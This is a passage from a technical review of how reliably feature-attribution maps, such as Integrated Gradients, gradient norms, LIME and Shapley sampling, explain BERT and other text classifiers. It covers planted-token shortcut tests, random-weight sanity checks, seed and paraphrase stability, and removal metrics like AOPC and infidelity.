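The mean ranks suggest that the failing gradient methods didn't simply overlook the planted tokens. With a single token in SST2, Input X Gradient had a precision of 0.29 and a mean rank of 17. A random ranking of the LSTM's tokens had a mean rank of 11, so the sentences have about 21 tokens, or slightly more after BERT's tokenizer has cut up the rarer words. In 29% of the sentences, the planted token has rank 1. For the overall average to be 17, its average rank in the others must be

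$$\frac{17 - 0.29 \times 1}{0.71} \approx 23.5,$$

which is at or near the bottom. The same calculation puts the token near the bottom on IMDB and Toxicity too.

Input X Gradient therefore appears to give the decisive token an extreme score in most texts, but the score is often negative. On a coloured map, the token that produced the prediction would look like the strongest evidence against it. Using a norm avoids this mistake because it discards the sign. A developer could rank the words by their norm, then change the top words to see which way the prediction moves.

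On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as Input X Gradient in all nine combinations. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a thousand steps from zero are no better than one. A likely reason is BERT's normalisation layer, which ignores the scale of each token's vector. If the zeros replace the whole embedding (including its position and type), shrinking the vectors towards zero doesn't change the output until they practically reach it. In symbols, $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ for any $\alpha > 0$, and it follows that

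$$\nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla f(x).$$

Every gradient along the path then points in the same direction as the gradient at the text itself. Averaging them multiplies all the Input X Gradient scores by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. This also explains why the choice between logit and probability mattered with the mask but not with the zero baseline.

### A different order on the LSTM

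The ranking reverses on the LSTM, where Input X Gradient found every single-token shortcut, while the gradient norm found only 37% of those in Toxicity. On the two-token shortcuts, the gradient norm had a precision between 0.50 and 0.56, about what a method gets if it finds only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, make its gradients less noisy.

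A method that did well on a simple shortcut could do poorly on a harder one, even on the same network. Input X Gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.35 on the LSTM when the IMDB shortcut changed from a single token to a token in context. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.67 on the same test, so the path matters in a network without BERT's normalisation layer. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.43 on BERT is surely too large for that.

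### Planting whole sentences

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, test existing classifiers without retraining them. They build a text, called a mosaic, from several sentences that a classifier labels correctly, half from a target class and half from other classes. Positive attributions for the target class should fall on the target sentences, and negative attributions on the others.

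The TextFocus score is the proportion of all attribution that falls on the correct side. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the sizes of the positive and negative attributions in the target sentences, and $O^+$ and $O^-$ those in the other sentences, with each sentence's total divided by its length. Then

$$\mathrm{TextFocus} = \frac{T^+ + O^-}{T^+ + T^- + O^+ + O^-}.$$

The paper's formula doesn't take absolute values, so correct positive and negative attributions would cancel out, but the reported scores only make sense with absolute values. Suppose a positive and a negative sentence of equal length form a mosaic, and "positive" is the target. If the positive sentence has attributions of 6 and −1 and the negative one has 2 and −5, then 11 of the 14 units of attribution have the correct sign, and the score is 0.79. A map with random signs scores about 0.5.

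Mariotti and colleagues used Captum to explain three DistilBERT classifiers, one trained on SST2, one on IMDB and one on tweets that express one of six emotions. Each mosaic had four sentences, or two reviews for IMDB.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, Input X Gradient, DeepLift, GradientShap | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

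LIME does well and Input X Gradient does badly, as in the shortcut test on BERT. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the signed components, a method that also failed in the shortcut test, so the gradient's poor score doesn't contradict the earlier success of the gradient norm. TextFocus couldn't have shown the norm's strength anyway, because a norm gives only positive scores. If the sentences of both classes influence the prediction equally, about half of the total score falls on the wrong sentences, even when the norm measures that influence perfectly.

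Integrated Gradients did well in TextFocus with every baseline, including padding, but missed most of the planted tokens with padding on BERT. One reason for the difference may be that TextFocus adds up scores over whole sentences, so the total can still be correct when the decisive word ranks only fifth. A score of 0.918 shows that the method can separate favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, which is easier than finding the word that mattered most.

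The ground truth is also less certain than with planted tokens. As Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge, a favourable review may contain some criticism, and a correct map would lose points for marking it as negative. They found no significant effect of sentence order on the results, but a classifier trained on single reviews may still handle a mixture of four in unusual ways.

### Cues that a model uses only in part

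A made-up token that always determines the label is an extreme shortcut. In real data, a name might only make a negative label more likely, and the model would combine it with evidence from the rest of the review. The made-up tokens also get their meaning entirely from fine-tuning, whereas real words already have meaning from pre-training. The gradient norm's near-perfect results may depend partly on these conditions.

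In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as a more natural shortcut. They replaced names in short excerpts from IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training examples and another only in negative ones. These examples made up 0.3% of the training data. The classifier was GPT-2, an early generative language model that they adapted to choose between two labels.

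The model relied on the names, but not exclusively. It classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced them. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified nearly every review in which the name did not match the review's tone. When they appeared in 0.1% of the data and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4 percentage points.

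When a classifier relies only partly on the planted name, nobody knows in advance where the name should rank. It may rightly come first in one review and behind "dull" in another. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore compared the planted name's score with the score of a random name in the same review. They found that LIME separated the two groups of scores better than Integrated Gradients did, regardless of the shortcut's frequency, but they didn't test the gradient norm. The scores therefore contain information about the shortcut, but a reader of the map might not notice it, because a developer can't make this comparison without already suspecting a particular name.

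Zhou and colleagues worked out how large the cue's share should be when other features also help. In a two-class dataset, keep each original label with probability $r$ (at least one half), flip it otherwise, and add a cue that always matches the new label. Let $a_C$ and $a_O$ be the model's accuracy with only the cue and with only the original features, and assume it is perfect with both. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The Shapley value averages the gain from adding the cue first and adding it last:

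$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_C - 0.5) + (1 - a_O)\big].$$

A perfect model must use the cue, so $a_C = 1$, and $a_O$ can't exceed $r$. The total gain to divide is 0.5, so the cue's share is at least $1.5 - r$. If $r$ is 0.8, the cue should get between 70% and 100% of the credit. Many of Zhou and colleagues' maps for bird photographs fell outside the permitted range, including some made with SHAP. They didn't repeat this experiment on text.

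Their text experiments tested attention weights, which people also display as coloured words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer reached an accuracy of over 97%, which is only possible if it uses these articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so the attention map didn't reveal the cue.

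A model can also use the *absence* of a cue. If only negative reviews contained "zeroa", a classifier could treat every review without it as positive, and a map can't highlight a word that isn't there. Bastings and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by planting a token for each class, and their models must also classify ordinary reviews without planted tokens. Real shortcuts may well involve a cue that appears in only one class, though. In the bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues found that the maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the clue.

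### How Bastings and colleagues respond

Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts might give different results, and that they tested only two-class tasks in English. They defend using word-based shortcuts by arguing that maps score individual tokens and that text classifiers often learn such rules. A reader could hardly work out a grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, even if every highlight were correct. Because sentiment words might compete with the planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues also tested texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

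Filippova and Ebert recommend the gradient's L2 norm for checking whether BERT classifiers have learned simple patterns, but they want developers to repeat the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or on overlap between two texts. Zhou and colleagues give much the same advice. Before explaining the real model, a developer should train one that is certain to use a known feature and test the planned method on it. This is more reliable than copying a ranking of methods from a different network, but it requires extra training, and the developer has to guess which kind of shortcut to plant.

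That guess is a serious limitation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training data and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods, including feature attribution, were ineffective. A high precision at $k$ shows that the decisive token is at the top of the list, but the user still has to recognise it as a shortcut.

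### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm only parts of the earlier rankings. LIME again finds shortcuts better than Integrated Gradients in the GPT-2 experiment, but none of the newer tests measures how well the gradient norm finds a planted cue.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed the test by making every token useless for predicting the label. They trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. Over many texts, the highest-scoring token should then appear equally often at each position. They measured departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

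| Method | BERT, three datasets | ModernBERT, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |

The plain gradient favoured certain positions most strongly in five of the six cases. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. Part of this preference may be faithful, because a model that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to its first token. But the methods disagree about the same models, so at least some of the preference comes from the methods. Developers who use gradients therefore have reason to be wary of a highlighted first word, although the finding may not apply equally to the L2 norm.

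The pattern changed when the models had a real task, recognising statements about cause and effect. In texts that contained such statements, Integrated Gradients was the method most biased towards particular sentence positions on BERT, and a version of SHAP was the most biased on ModernBERT. So the gradient's bias on meaningless text doesn't predict which method will be most biased on real text.

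In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested larger generative models by joining a passage from a story to a science passage that answers a question. The score is the attribution on the relevant science words minus the attribution on the story. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, while their own method, HETA, scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

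These numbers are weak evidence against Integrated Gradients. HETA's attributions can't be negative and, according to the paper, they add up to one for each text, so its score should never exceed 1. Two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, also chose which words counted as evidence. A model that learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves may answer without using the passage, and the experiment doesn't include an accuracy check like the one Bastings and colleagues ran on their planted tokens.

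A method that reliably finds one short piece of evidence may not do as well on sentiment, which is often spread over a whole review. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the highest-scoring tokens. Several methods were competitive when the answer depended on a single passage, but all except the paper's own did much worse on IMDB reviews. Input X Gradient scored 29.15 overall on questions about a passage and 1.69 on the reviews. Scores from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that a method that finds "zeroa" could still miss much of the evidence in a review that criticises a film in every sentence.

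## Random weights, retrained models and reworded sentences: when the map should change

Some tests need no planted tokens and compare two maps of the same text, made before and after a change. Erasing what the model has learned should change the map, because the computation it explained no longer exists. The map should stay much the same if only an irrelevant detail changes.

It is hard to be sure that a detail is irrelevant, though. A second training run may produce a model that relies on different words, and a classifier may respond differently to two synonyms. In either case, a different map could be correct.

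| Change | Expected map | Possible excuse for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of the trained weights | very different | the input leaves little else to highlight |
| A new random seed for training | nearly the same | the new model uses other words |
| A rewording with the same meaning and prediction | nearly the same | the model reacts to the wording |
| A new random seed for the attribution method | nearly the same | none |

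### Random weights in image networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the random-weights test for image classifiers. They took a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and made a new map of the same picture. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained.

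They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp outlines without a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird", regardless of what the network computed. This failure doesn't occur in BERT, where Guided Backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient.

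Integrated Gradients and Input X Gradient had mixed results. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had become random, and ranking the scores by absolute value gave an order similar to the original. But when the ranking included the signs, its correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

Both methods multiply a slope by the input or by its distance from the baseline. Only the slope depends on the weights. If a black pixel has the value zero and the baseline is black, that pixel scores zero in every network, so the outline of a white digit on a black background remains visible however the weights change. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed picture by random vectors instead of gradients, the picture's structure dominated the product, especially when many pixels were zero.

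Captum's BERT tutorial keeps the special tokens in its baseline, so they score zero whether the network's weights are trained or randomized, much like black pixels in an image. Including these tokens in the comparison may show more agreement between the two maps than there is among the words.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use simple tasks of their own to argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original experiments, so some of the conclusions may reflect those original tasks more than the methods. This could happen with the digits. Only the white strokes differ from a black baseline, so only they can contribute to the output, whether the network is trained or random. A map that highlights the strokes is then right for both networks, and the method isn't at fault if the strokes stay highlighted after the weights are randomized.

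### The same test on BERT

Captum developers Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on text in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST2, then randomised its weights in stages from the classifier downwards. At each stage they made two maps, one with ordinary Integrated Gradients and one that omitted the multiplier, leaving only the average slopes.

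On an image network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third layer onwards, while the ordinary maps still showed the picture. On BERT, the median cosine similarity between the original and new word scores was close to zero with or without the multiplier.

The first reason Kokhlikyan and colleagues give is that the numbers in an embedding form no visible pattern like an outline. The second is that developers add up the scores within each token's embedding, so positive and negative products cancel.

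The second reason depends on the sum. Let $d_j$ be the distance between a token's embedding and the baseline in dimension $j$, and suppose that the slopes $g_j$ in a ruined network are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\sum_j d_j g_j \ \text{ has mean } 0 \text{ and standard deviation } \sigma\lVert d\rVert, \qquad \sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2 g_j^2} \approx \sigma\lVert d\rVert.$$

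The sum gets a new sign and size with every new set of weights. The L2 norm of the same products stays about the same, so it would rank the tokens by their distance from the baseline however the weights turned out. The good result on BERT therefore applies to Captum's usual sum and may not hold for a norm of the multiplied scores. (The gradient norm that found nearly all the planted tokens has no multiplier, so this problem doesn't affect it.)

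The contrast between pictures and text is also weaker than it looks, because the paper mainly used a measure of visual structure for the pictures and cosine similarity for the text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured rank correlation on the pictures, it too fell to about zero after the first randomised layer, with and without the multiplier, so Integrated Gradients passes on pictures as well by that measure. A stricter test on text would compare absolute values, to see whether the same words keep large scores while their signs change. That is plausible, because Input X Gradient appeared to give planted tokens extreme scores with the wrong sign.

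Cosine similarity can also stay high when the map has changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image classifier that produces its own maps, and the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963. The overlap between their top tenths was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The scores were all positive or zero, and two such maps always have a high cosine if their scores are fairly even. For example, if the scores of four words change from 5, 4, 4 and 4 to 4, 4, 4 and 5, the cosine is 0.99 although a different word is on top. Gradient norms are never negative either, so word maps based on them are better compared by ranks or top words.

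Captum's usual display would hide part of the effect of randomizing the weights, because it divides the scores by their norm and so produces strong colours even when their total is close to zero. For "it is such a fantastic movie", the scores added up to 4.34 in the trained BERT and to −0.84 once the classifier layer was random. With more random layers, the total stayed within 0.53 of zero, meaning the model hardly distinguished the sentence from the baseline.

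The evidence on text is thin. The similarity scores come from ten random draws per layer, mostly for one sentence, with a check on ten sentences. The label test consists of a few example maps, which looked different after BERT was trained on shuffled labels.

A method can also pass both checks and still be uninformative, which is why Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that turned the model's weights into arbitrary colours would pass easily. Integrated Gradients passed on BERT, but in the shortcut experiments with a zero baseline, its precision in finding the planted tokens was below 50%.

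### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning depends on a random seed, which determines the classifier's starting weights, the order of the training texts and which internal values the model drops during training. Two runs with different seeds usually give about the same accuracy, and ideally they would also give about the same maps.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on classifiers built from pretrained transformers. The overlap measure was the Jaccard index of the top quarter of the words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of top words in two maps, then

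$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In a text of 20 words, each set has five words. If the maps share three of them, the union has seven words and the index is 3/7, or 0.43, which is lower than the 60% a reader might expect from three shared words out of five. Two random rankings would score about 0.14.

Zafar and colleagues compared models that differed only in their initialisation, and a trained model with an untrained one. In both cases, the results deviated from what one would expect of reliable maps. The second test is milder than the one Adebayo and colleagues used, because the "untrained" model had a random classifier on top of an encoder already pre-trained on large amounts of text. This shared pre-training may explain any partial agreement between its map and the trained model's.

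*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, an earlier paper from 2019, reported the same kind of instability. When the experiments were repeated with 100 seeds, a significant proportion of the explanations, including LIME maps for film reviews and news articles, depended on the particular training run.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured the disagreement more fully. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, 200 times to distinguish news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies ranged from 95.4% to 96.6% and didn't differ significantly. For two news texts of about 50 tokens that every model classified the same way, they made maps with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and correlated the maps across models.

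The correlation was 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on the other. Using only the 50 best models raised these figures slightly, to 0.18 and 0.47. On one article, two of the models highlighted mostly punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third highlighted political actors such as the parties, the government and the European Union. Any of these maps could plausibly explain how a news report differs from an opinion piece, and a developer who had trained only one model would have seen only one of them.

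Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 style features, such as quotation marks and first-person pronouns. Training it always produces the same solution and therefore the same map, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

### Can two different maps both be right?

If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", one classifier may rely on the first word and another on the second. Both will classify the review as negative, but a faithful method should give them different maps. Implementation invariance allows this because it requires identical maps only for models that give the same output on every possible input.

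*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) assumes the opposite. It argues that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, with consistently high accuracy, probably use comparable features, so a reliable method should highlight the same ones. That is plausible when the input contains only one good clue, but a long review or news article usually contains many.

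In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) controlled the number of clues to a sentence's class. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences in which only a first name, "John" or "James", determined the class. They fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times and selected 100 models, all of which classified every test sentence correctly. The LRP maps of these models agreed almost perfectly, and only the name had a high score.

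They then replaced "James" with a random word. The models still classified perfectly, but only the absence of "John" now marked the second class. For texts in that class, agreement fell to about 0.7. A map can't highlight a missing word, so the relevance went mainly to the start and end of the sentence and the words around the replacement.

This 0.7 isn't directly comparable with the French results, because Loncour and colleagues correlated each map with the average of all the others, and averaging removes much of the individual variation. If any two maps have a correlation of $\rho$, one map's correlation with the average of many others is about $\sqrt{\rho}$. An agreement of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two single maps. On the same scale, the two French news texts would have scored roughly 0.4 and 0.65.

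The "John" and "James" result supports the objection. When the models had to use the same word, their LRP maps agreed, so different weights alone don't make the maps differ. Part of the disagreement on news articles may therefore reflect real differences between the models. The sentences without "John" are evidence against the objection, because all the models had learned to check for that name and their maps still differed. So maps can disagree because the models work differently or because the method can't show what the models have in common.

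A developer can try to separate these causes by deleting the words each map highlights and measuring the effect on both models. Suppose model A's map highlights "awful" and model B's map highlights "dreadful". If both maps are faithful, deleting "awful" should affect A more than B, and deleting "dreadful" should affect B more than A. If both models react alike to both deletions, at least one map is misleading. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

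Even if all the maps are faithful, their disagreement limits what anyone can conclude from one of them. Each map describes one set of weights, so it can't show that news reports in general are recognisable by their conjunctions, and it may be out of date as soon as the developer retrains the model. Bogaert and colleagues give the example of an automated legal judgment. If equally accurate models produce very different justifications for the same judgment, giving the defendant only one of them is partly arbitrary.

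Good accuracy is no protection against deliberate deception either, because a developer can train a model to give misleading gradient maps.

### Small noise on the embeddings

Captum's max-sensitivity metric measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for the input $x$, and $y$ is a nearby input, then

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert}.$$

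By default, the library shifts every number in the input by a random amount of at most $r$, computes a new map, repeats this several times and returns the largest relative change in the map. A value of 0.05 means the largest change it found was 5% of the size of the original map. The true maximum may be larger, since a few random draws can easily miss the shift that changes the map most.

In the 2020 Captum paper, the values for six short film-review sentences lie between 0.02 and 0.05 with a radius of 0.03, so Integrated Gradients looks very stable on this model. On BERT, Kokhlikyan and colleagues got an average of 0.33 over ten sentences, even with a smaller radius of 0.02. The figures don't compare the models fairly, because the same radius can be small relative to one model's embeddings and large relative to another's.

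This noise moves every embedding by a small amount, whereas changing "horrible" to "awful" replaces one word's embedding with another's and leaves the other words as they are. A low value of the metric shows that the map is smooth close to the original sentence, but the nearest real paraphrase may lie well outside that region.

Max-sensitivity also can't detect a ruined model. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced BERT's layers with random weights, average max-sensitivity stayed between 0.27 and 0.34 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, and between 0.033 and 0.035 without the multiplier. Infidelity, Captum's other metric, also remained low. The maps were as stable as before, even though they had become meaningless. Low max-sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a method's maps can be trusted unless the method has also passed the random-weights test.

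### Sentences that mean nearly the same

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, tested maps on reworded texts from five datasets, using six architectures, including BERT and RoBERTa. They computed many of the maps with Captum. For each text, they looked for a rewording that changed the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class, so their results describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

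In one example, a news item about Romania's wish for an American military base, the probability of the class "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the two Integrated Gradients maps was −0.07. For a film review, the correlation was 0.18. No architecture was clearly more robust than the others under the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

Rewordings found for one model or method also disturbed the maps of others. With about a tenth of the words changed, some of these rewordings lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random rewordings did.

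But some of the rewordings changed the meaning. The Romanian item originally named Rumsfeld and the altered version named Clinton, so a reader would expect at least part of the map to change. Ivankay and several of the same colleagues acknowledged the weakness in a later paper. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, point out that the earlier study ignored how far the meaning had moved and often produced unnatural sentences. They propose dividing the change in the map by the change in the text:

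$$k = \frac{\text{distance between the two maps}}{\text{distance between the two texts}}.$$

The distance between two maps is $(1 - \text{correlation})/2$. One of the paper's measures of distance between texts is based on how similar the sentences are in meaning. A high $k$ means a small rewording changed the map a lot.

One example is the review "press the delete key". The earlier study's method changed it to "newspaper the delete key", which is nonsense, yet the maps for the original and the altered version had a correlation of 0.6. The new method changed it to "hit the delete key", which means the same thing, and the correlation was −0.05. This gives a $k$ of about 1 for the nonsense and 30 for the good paraphrase. Across most of the models, methods and datasets, the more natural rewordings raised the overall estimate of fragility by 30 to 50% when the researchers measured distance by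 meaning, so unnatural wording can't account for the earlier results.

"Hit" may still be an unlucky choice for film reviews, where the word often describes a success. The model's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.99 to 0.95, so it may have processed the two verbs differently even though the label stayed the same, and a faithful map would then have to change. A correlation over so few tokens can also change a lot when only one or two scores do.

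The choice of method matters here too. The 2022 study on fooling explanations used a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients. With that baseline, the method was no better than Input X Gradient at finding planted tokens in BERT, so the study's results might be less severe with a better one. But the plain gradient was also vulnerable, even though the study scored it with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which did so well in the shortcut test. A method can apparently find a single decisive token reliably and still give unstable maps when the evidence is spread over a sentence.

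Ordinary paraphrases seem to change the maps less. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compared SHAP explanations before and after paraphrasing for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on SST-2 and IMDB. Its stability score fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 9% and 23%. On the SST-2 test set, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. But DistilBERT scored only 0.006 on the original sentences, so the choice of model affected the score far more than paraphrasing did.

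The most important word may stay in first place even when the words below it change order. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) gives an example of LIME applied to a text about medical symptoms. "Headaches" has a weight of 2.80 in the original and between 2.85 and 3.06 in four altered versions, and it ranks first in all of them. The next five words in the original have weights between 0.21 and 0.30, so a tiny change could reorder them. "Sensitivity" falls from second place to fifth in one version. A rank correlation would indicate serious instability, although the map's main result, that "headaches" matters most, is unchanged.

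### Running the same method twice

LIME and Shapley Value Sampling can each give different maps from one run to the next, even for the same text and model, because both use random samples. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation don't have this problem, as long as the developer switches off the random steps that the model uses in training.

*S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient record from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies of the record each time, and recorded the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The test used a random forest on tabular data, so the result only suggests what might happen on text.

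*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on text classifiers, varying the number of altered copies of each text around a default of 5,000. On IMDB reviews, when LIME used fewer than 4,000 copies, slight changes in that number produced very different maps. Captum's LIME uses 50 by default, so a developer who keeps that setting for a 200-word review will probably get a map that depends heavily on which copies were randomly drawn.

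Using more copies makes repeated maps more consistent but takes longer. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the model takes up most of LIME's time, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer copies, which makes repeated maps even less consistent.

Attributions from Shapley Value Sampling can vary substantially between runs, even for the earlier review with two interchangeable insults, "awful" and "dreadful", whose true Shapley values are 0.5 each. In any order, the insult that comes first changes the score by 1 and the other changes nothing. Captum samples 25 random orders by default, an odd number, so the two words can't tie. In about 42% of runs, their estimated values differ by at least 0.2, for example 0.6 and 0.4. The map would then rank one word clearly higher, and the next run might reverse them.

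A completeness check cannot detect this sampling error, because the changes along each order add up to the same total, so the scores sum correctly in every run however that total is divided among the tokens. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes 100 orders instead of 25, or about 2,000 model runs instead of 500 for a text of 20 tokens.

Words that don't interact with others have no such error. In the README network, the score of $x_2$ has none, while the score of $x_1$ has a standard error of 0.05 around its true value of −0.341. The uncertainty therefore varies between words in the same map and is greatest for words whose effect depends strongly on which others are present.

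*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed or sampling deterministically. A fixed seed lets others check a result by reproducing the map, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error, and it hides that error from the reader. Running the method with several seeds and looking at the spread of each word's score is more informative. In the LIME example, if the scores varied by 0.1 between runs, "headaches" would still rank first, but the order of the next five words would be meaningless.

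## Deleting the highlighted words: what removal tests measure

A removal test compares a map with the model's behaviour, whereas the random-weights and paraphrase tests compare one map with another. It deletes the highest-ranked words from the text, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the map correctly identifies the words that mattered, the fall should be large. The results that favoured a mask baseline over padding came from tests like this, and researchers who propose new attribution methods rely on them heavily. But the size of the fall also depends on how the classifier handles text with missing words and how many words it bases its prediction on, neither of which is related to the map.

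### Turning a ranking into a score

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures from the baseline experiments, come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for language models that give reasons for their predictions. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x$ the text and $R$ the set of top-ranked words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone}).$$

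A good map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the top words lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and *low* sufficiency, because keeping only those words leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.

Suppose a classifier gives "a dull and lifeless film" a 0.96 probability of being negative, and a map ranks the words from most to least important as "dull", "lifeless", "film", "and", "a". The probabilities in this example are invented.

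| Words removed | Probability, removing from the top | Probability, removing from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing only the top word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.04, which makes the map look almost worthless. Removing the top two gives 0.46. The map is the same in both cases, but either adjective alone is enough for a confident prediction, so the probability barely falls until both are gone. Sufficiency is 0.06 if only "dull" stays and 0.01 if both adjectives stay.

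The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing a number of words. It removes the words one after another and averages the fall over all $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[p(x) - p(x \text{ without the first } k \text{ words})\big].$$

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) treats comprehensiveness and sufficiency as this average with the words removed in opposite orders. For the invented sentence, removing the highest-ranked words first lowers the probability by 0.04, 0.46, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.46, an average of 0.374. Removing the lowest-ranked words first gives an average of 0.106. If a second map wrongly ranked "film" first, and the probabilities after each removal were 0.95, 0.91, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, its AOPC would be 0.286.

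Papers compute the average differently, so their numbers often can't be compared. Sanyal and Ren removed a fixed 20% of the words. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives a formula that divides by one more than the number of steps, which would turn 0.374 into 0.312. Others remove 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the words and average the nine results.

### Captum's infidelity metric

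Captum computes none of these scores. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) count 22 attribution methods in the library but only two evaluation metrics, infidelity and sensitivity. A developer who wants a removal test therefore has to write it or use another package.

Infidelity changes the input at random and checks whether the attributions predict the change in output. For scores that measure contribution, let $r_i$ be the fraction of the way that feature $i$ moves towards its baseline, $x_r$ the altered input and $\phi_i$ the feature's score. Then

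$$\mathrm{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\Big(\sum_i r_i\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_r)\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

For a plain gradient, $r_i$ is the amount subtracted from the feature itself. A perfect infidelity score is zero. Unlike AOPC, which uses only the ranking of the words, infidelity also depends on the sizes and signs of their attribution scores.

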